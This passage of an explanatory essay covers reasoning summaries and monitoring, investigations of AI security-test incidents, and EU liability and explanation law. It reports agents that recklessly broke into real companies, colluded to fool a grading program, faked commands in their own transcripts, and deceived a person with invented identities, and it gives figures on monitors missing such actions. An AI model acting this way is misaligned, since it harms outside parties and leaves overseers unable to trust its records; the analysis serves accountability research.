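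| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Summary looks sound | 855 | 60 |
| Summary looks flawed | 45 | 40 |

An evaluator who reads only the summaries would judge 8.5% of the solutions unsound, which is close to the true 10%. But more than half of the solutions judged unsound would be sound, and most of the unsound ones would pass. An overall rate can therefore be about right even when the verdicts on individual solutions are unreliable.

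Summaries also distort the hint test. If a model acknowledges a hint in 70% of the relevant cases and the summaries keep half of those acknowledgements, the measured rate is 35%. The evaluator might then blame the model for the summariser's omissions. Evaluators also can't run tests that cut or alter the reasoning, because the summary isn't the text the model continued from.

An evaluator who can't read any reasoning can still vary the question, or ask for an argument or certificate with the answer, but needs more cases to notice a problem. The earlier example illustrates this with a system whose reasoning is unsound in 10% of runs but whose answer is wrong in only 1%, again assuming that summaries preserve 40% of the errors.

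| What the evaluator sees | Runs in which the flaw is visible | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 10% | 29 |
| Summary | 4% | 74 |
| Answer only | 1% | 299 |

The first row assumes that the text is faithful and that its reader recognises every unsound step.

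## Establishing what kind of failure occurred after harm

After an AI system harms someone, an investigator knows that it failed but still has to work out what kind of failure it was. If an agent in a security exercise breaks into a real company's computers, for example, the cause could be a mistake, recklessness or deliberate misconduct, and each needs a different remedy.

| Kind of failure | How the agent treated the target | Main remedy |
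|---|---|---|
| Mistake | It had good grounds to treat the target as part of the exercise | Correct the instructions or the test environment |
| Recklessness | It had signs that the target might be off limits and carried on without checking | Train it to check and stop, and block risky actions |
| Deliberate misconduct | It had recognised that the target was off limits and attacked anyway | Retrain or withdraw it, and re-examine its other work |

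Here, these words, which people normally use about each other, describe how a model's computation used the evidence it had. An investigator can study this without deciding whether the model is conscious.

### Signs that the surroundings were real

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. The prompts described a fictional exercise and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. No prompt specified which systems were in scope. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

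Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their stated reasoning. In September it withdrew that interpretation and regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the Mythos 5 incident to recklessness and to biased reasoning, by which it means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action.

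To test whether the model could recognise the signs, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. For 72%, it treated the results as part of the simulation, and for 27% it did not address whether they were real.

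Some of that gap is reasonable, because the model had read a prompt that ruled out internet access. Suppose the prompt makes it 99% likely that the surroundings are simulated, and each result is four times as likely in a real system as in a simulation. After one result, the chance that the surroundings are real is still only about 4%. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, and just five independent results would raise the odds to 1,024 (4⁵) to 99, or a 91% chance that the surroundings are real.

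If someone had built a very faithful copy of the internet, it would produce all of these results, so they wouldn't be independent. That possibility was a reason to run a test, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5 never tested it systematically.

Anthropic also edited the record of the incident and reran the model from the edited point. Adding signs of a real system just before the model committed to publishing the software raised the share of reruns whose reasoning allowed that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share that acted against outside targets stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the software by its original route, and in 22% of those reruns the model then looked for a simulated way to upload it.

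This is good evidence of recklessness, because the model's stated doubts hardly affected what it did. The evidence for deliberate misconduct is weaker. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning explicitly called its surroundings simulated, and in 44 of these, Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internals found a signal that the surroundings were real. But these tools can produce false findings, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own.

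### What the actions alone would not have settled

Two other models also attacked real companies, but Anthropic reached different verdicts on them.

| Model | What its reasoning contained | What reliably stopped it in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The surroundings were simulated, despite many signs that they were real | An explicit statement that the target was real |
| Internal research model | Long tests of the surroundings, then the conclusion that they were a replica of the internet | A sentence inserted into its reasoning that the surroundings were real |
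| Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company that formed part of the exercise | A message from the operator that prohibited access |

Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, which had almost the same name. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited reruns and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing an established business. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of those cases involved only harmless reading of pages and data. The model's error was therefore about whether it had permission, and it was also reckless because it almost never checked.

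The research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop is weak evidence of caution. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

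An investigator without the reasoning text would have seen three models attack real companies. Reruns could still have shown that Opus 4.7 responds to prohibitions and not to signs that a company is real, but only if someone had thought to test whether permission mattered. Mythos 5's failure would have been harder to classify. If it behaved the same after Anthropic added signs that the system was real, it might have missed them, which would be closer to a mistake, or noticed them and carried on. Its reasoning text is the main evidence that it noticed them.

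The reasoning text can also mislead, as the hint tests showed, and here it misled an automated monitor as well as Anthropic's first review. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. The text helped in the research model's case, because the monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. An investigator should therefore first reach a verdict from the actions, then check whether the reasoning changes it.

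### An investigation by outsiders

Anthropic was judging its own models, but has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning.

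OpenAI had meant each agent to take a cybersecurity test alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to fool the test's grading program. METR concludes that they realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. That is closer to deliberate misconduct than anything Anthropic established, because these agents weren't relying on a belief that Hugging Face was simulated or had given permission.

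The reasoning also helped show why agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% successfully faked some of the commands in their records. In the cases METR saw, their stated aim was always to trick an automated grader that would read the transcripts, never people. No such grader existed. Someone who saw only the tampering could reasonably have concluded that the agents were hiding their actions from their overseers.

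Tampering also weakens the usual assumption that a record of actions is more trustworthy than a model's account of its reasons. METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique, but it can't rule out that it missed subtler ones.

METR was more independent than Anthropic's own investigators, but it had fewer ways to test its conclusions. It couldn't run the main model involved, so it couldn't edit a transcript and see whether the behaviour changed. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information, though METR reports that it disclosed any redactions important to its conclusions. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such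 incidents routinely and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the findings.

Even when an AI system has clearly deceived someone, it can be unclear what kind of failure occurred. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that invented several identities to persuade a real person to accept malicious code. AISI still can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it treated them as part of a fictional test.

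### Product liability

A court can often avoid these questions by judging the product instead of the reasoning behind its output. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, even if they weren't careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

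A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose an insulin pump controlled by an AI system gives a patient a dangerous overdose. The patient must prove that the pump was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to show whether the system misread a sensor or had learned a bad rule.

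One bad output doesn't always prove a defect, because people can't expect every product to be perfect. A tool that misses 2% of tumours on scans might be as safe as patients are entitled to expect, in which case a single missed tumour wouldn't prove it defective. Evidence that the tool actually misses 10% would help a great deal in proving a defect, and ordinary output tests can provide that evidence.

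An article from the legal publisher Chambers points out that manufacturers usually know far more about their products than injured people do. The Directive therefore lets a claimant who has presented a plausible case ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

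A further presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes a defect or its causal link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or causal link they cannot prove is likely. An expert might show, for example, that the pump overdoses patients whenever two sensors disagree, without explaining why. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also generally escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Makers of neural networks may well try this defence.

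The Directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury and property damage. It therefore wouldn't help the companies whose systems Claude entered.

### Negligence

In a negligence case, a court broadly asks whether someone failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused harm that they had a duty to avoid, though the details vary between countries. A model isn't a legal person, so the court examines the conduct of its developer or user. A company can be negligent even if its model made an innocent mistake, and a model's recklessness doesn't prove that its developer was reckless.

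Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 is the kind of evidence such a court would want. The company trained one version with tasks designed to teach the model appropriate boundaries, and another without them. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

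The reasons for that choice would be central in a negligence case, but would matter little in a product liability case if the model was defective. Anthropic had only weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazier, and little evidence that they would help. A judge would also have to consider how the choice looked before the incident, to avoid the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found.

AISI similarly admitted that it deliberately gave its agents internet access, had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and didn't reassess the risk quickly enough as models improved. An investigator can establish this from records and interviews. The models' reasoning could still matter as evidence of what a developer should have foreseen. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have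 expected more serious forms.

### The right to an explanation

An automated decision can treat someone unfairly without injuring them or damaging their property. EU data protection law gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025). An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as insufficient.

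The CJEU held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. It must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula does not meet this requirement, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

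A fluent but unfaithful explanation should fail this test, because "actually applied" means that the explanation must state what caused the decision. "Your income is too low" might be a good justification for refusing a contract, but it would be false as an explanation if the system had relied on the customer's postcode. Changing the data could show that the explanation was wrong, if a different postcode changed the decision and a higher income did not.

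Some unfaithful explanations would pass such a check, as in the earlier example of the program that cancels digits only in the four fractions where doing so gives the right answer. Such an explanation might be good enough for a customer who wants to know what to change before applying again, even though it misdescribes the procedure.

Proof is a bigger problem because a customer usually can't run the system on altered data and depends on a regulator or court to do it. If a company let a language model make the decision and passed on the model's explanation, even the company might not know whether that explanation was true.

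### Accountability when nobody can read the reasoning

*Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. It opens with the attack on Hugging Face, which it calls a "conspiracy". That word implies knowledge and agreement, and METR's evidence for both came from the agents' messages and reasoning. Models now write out less of their reasoning, so investigators of a similar attack may have much less evidence.

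The strongest reply is that the law can hold a company responsible without knowing what happened inside its model. The patient with the insulin pump can win compensation either way, and the presumptions place much of the burden of an opaque product on the manufacturer. The presumptions may also encourage manufacturers to keep reasoning readable, since manufacturers need evidence to rebut them.

This reply works for harms that product liability covers, but paying compensation doesn't show a developer what to fix. If Anthropic had kept to its July explanation, closing the internet connection would have seemed like most of the remedy. Because it later diagnosed biased reasoning, it also tested a version of Mythos 5 trained on a wider range of alignment tasks. In simulated tests, that version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with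 4.1 for the released model.
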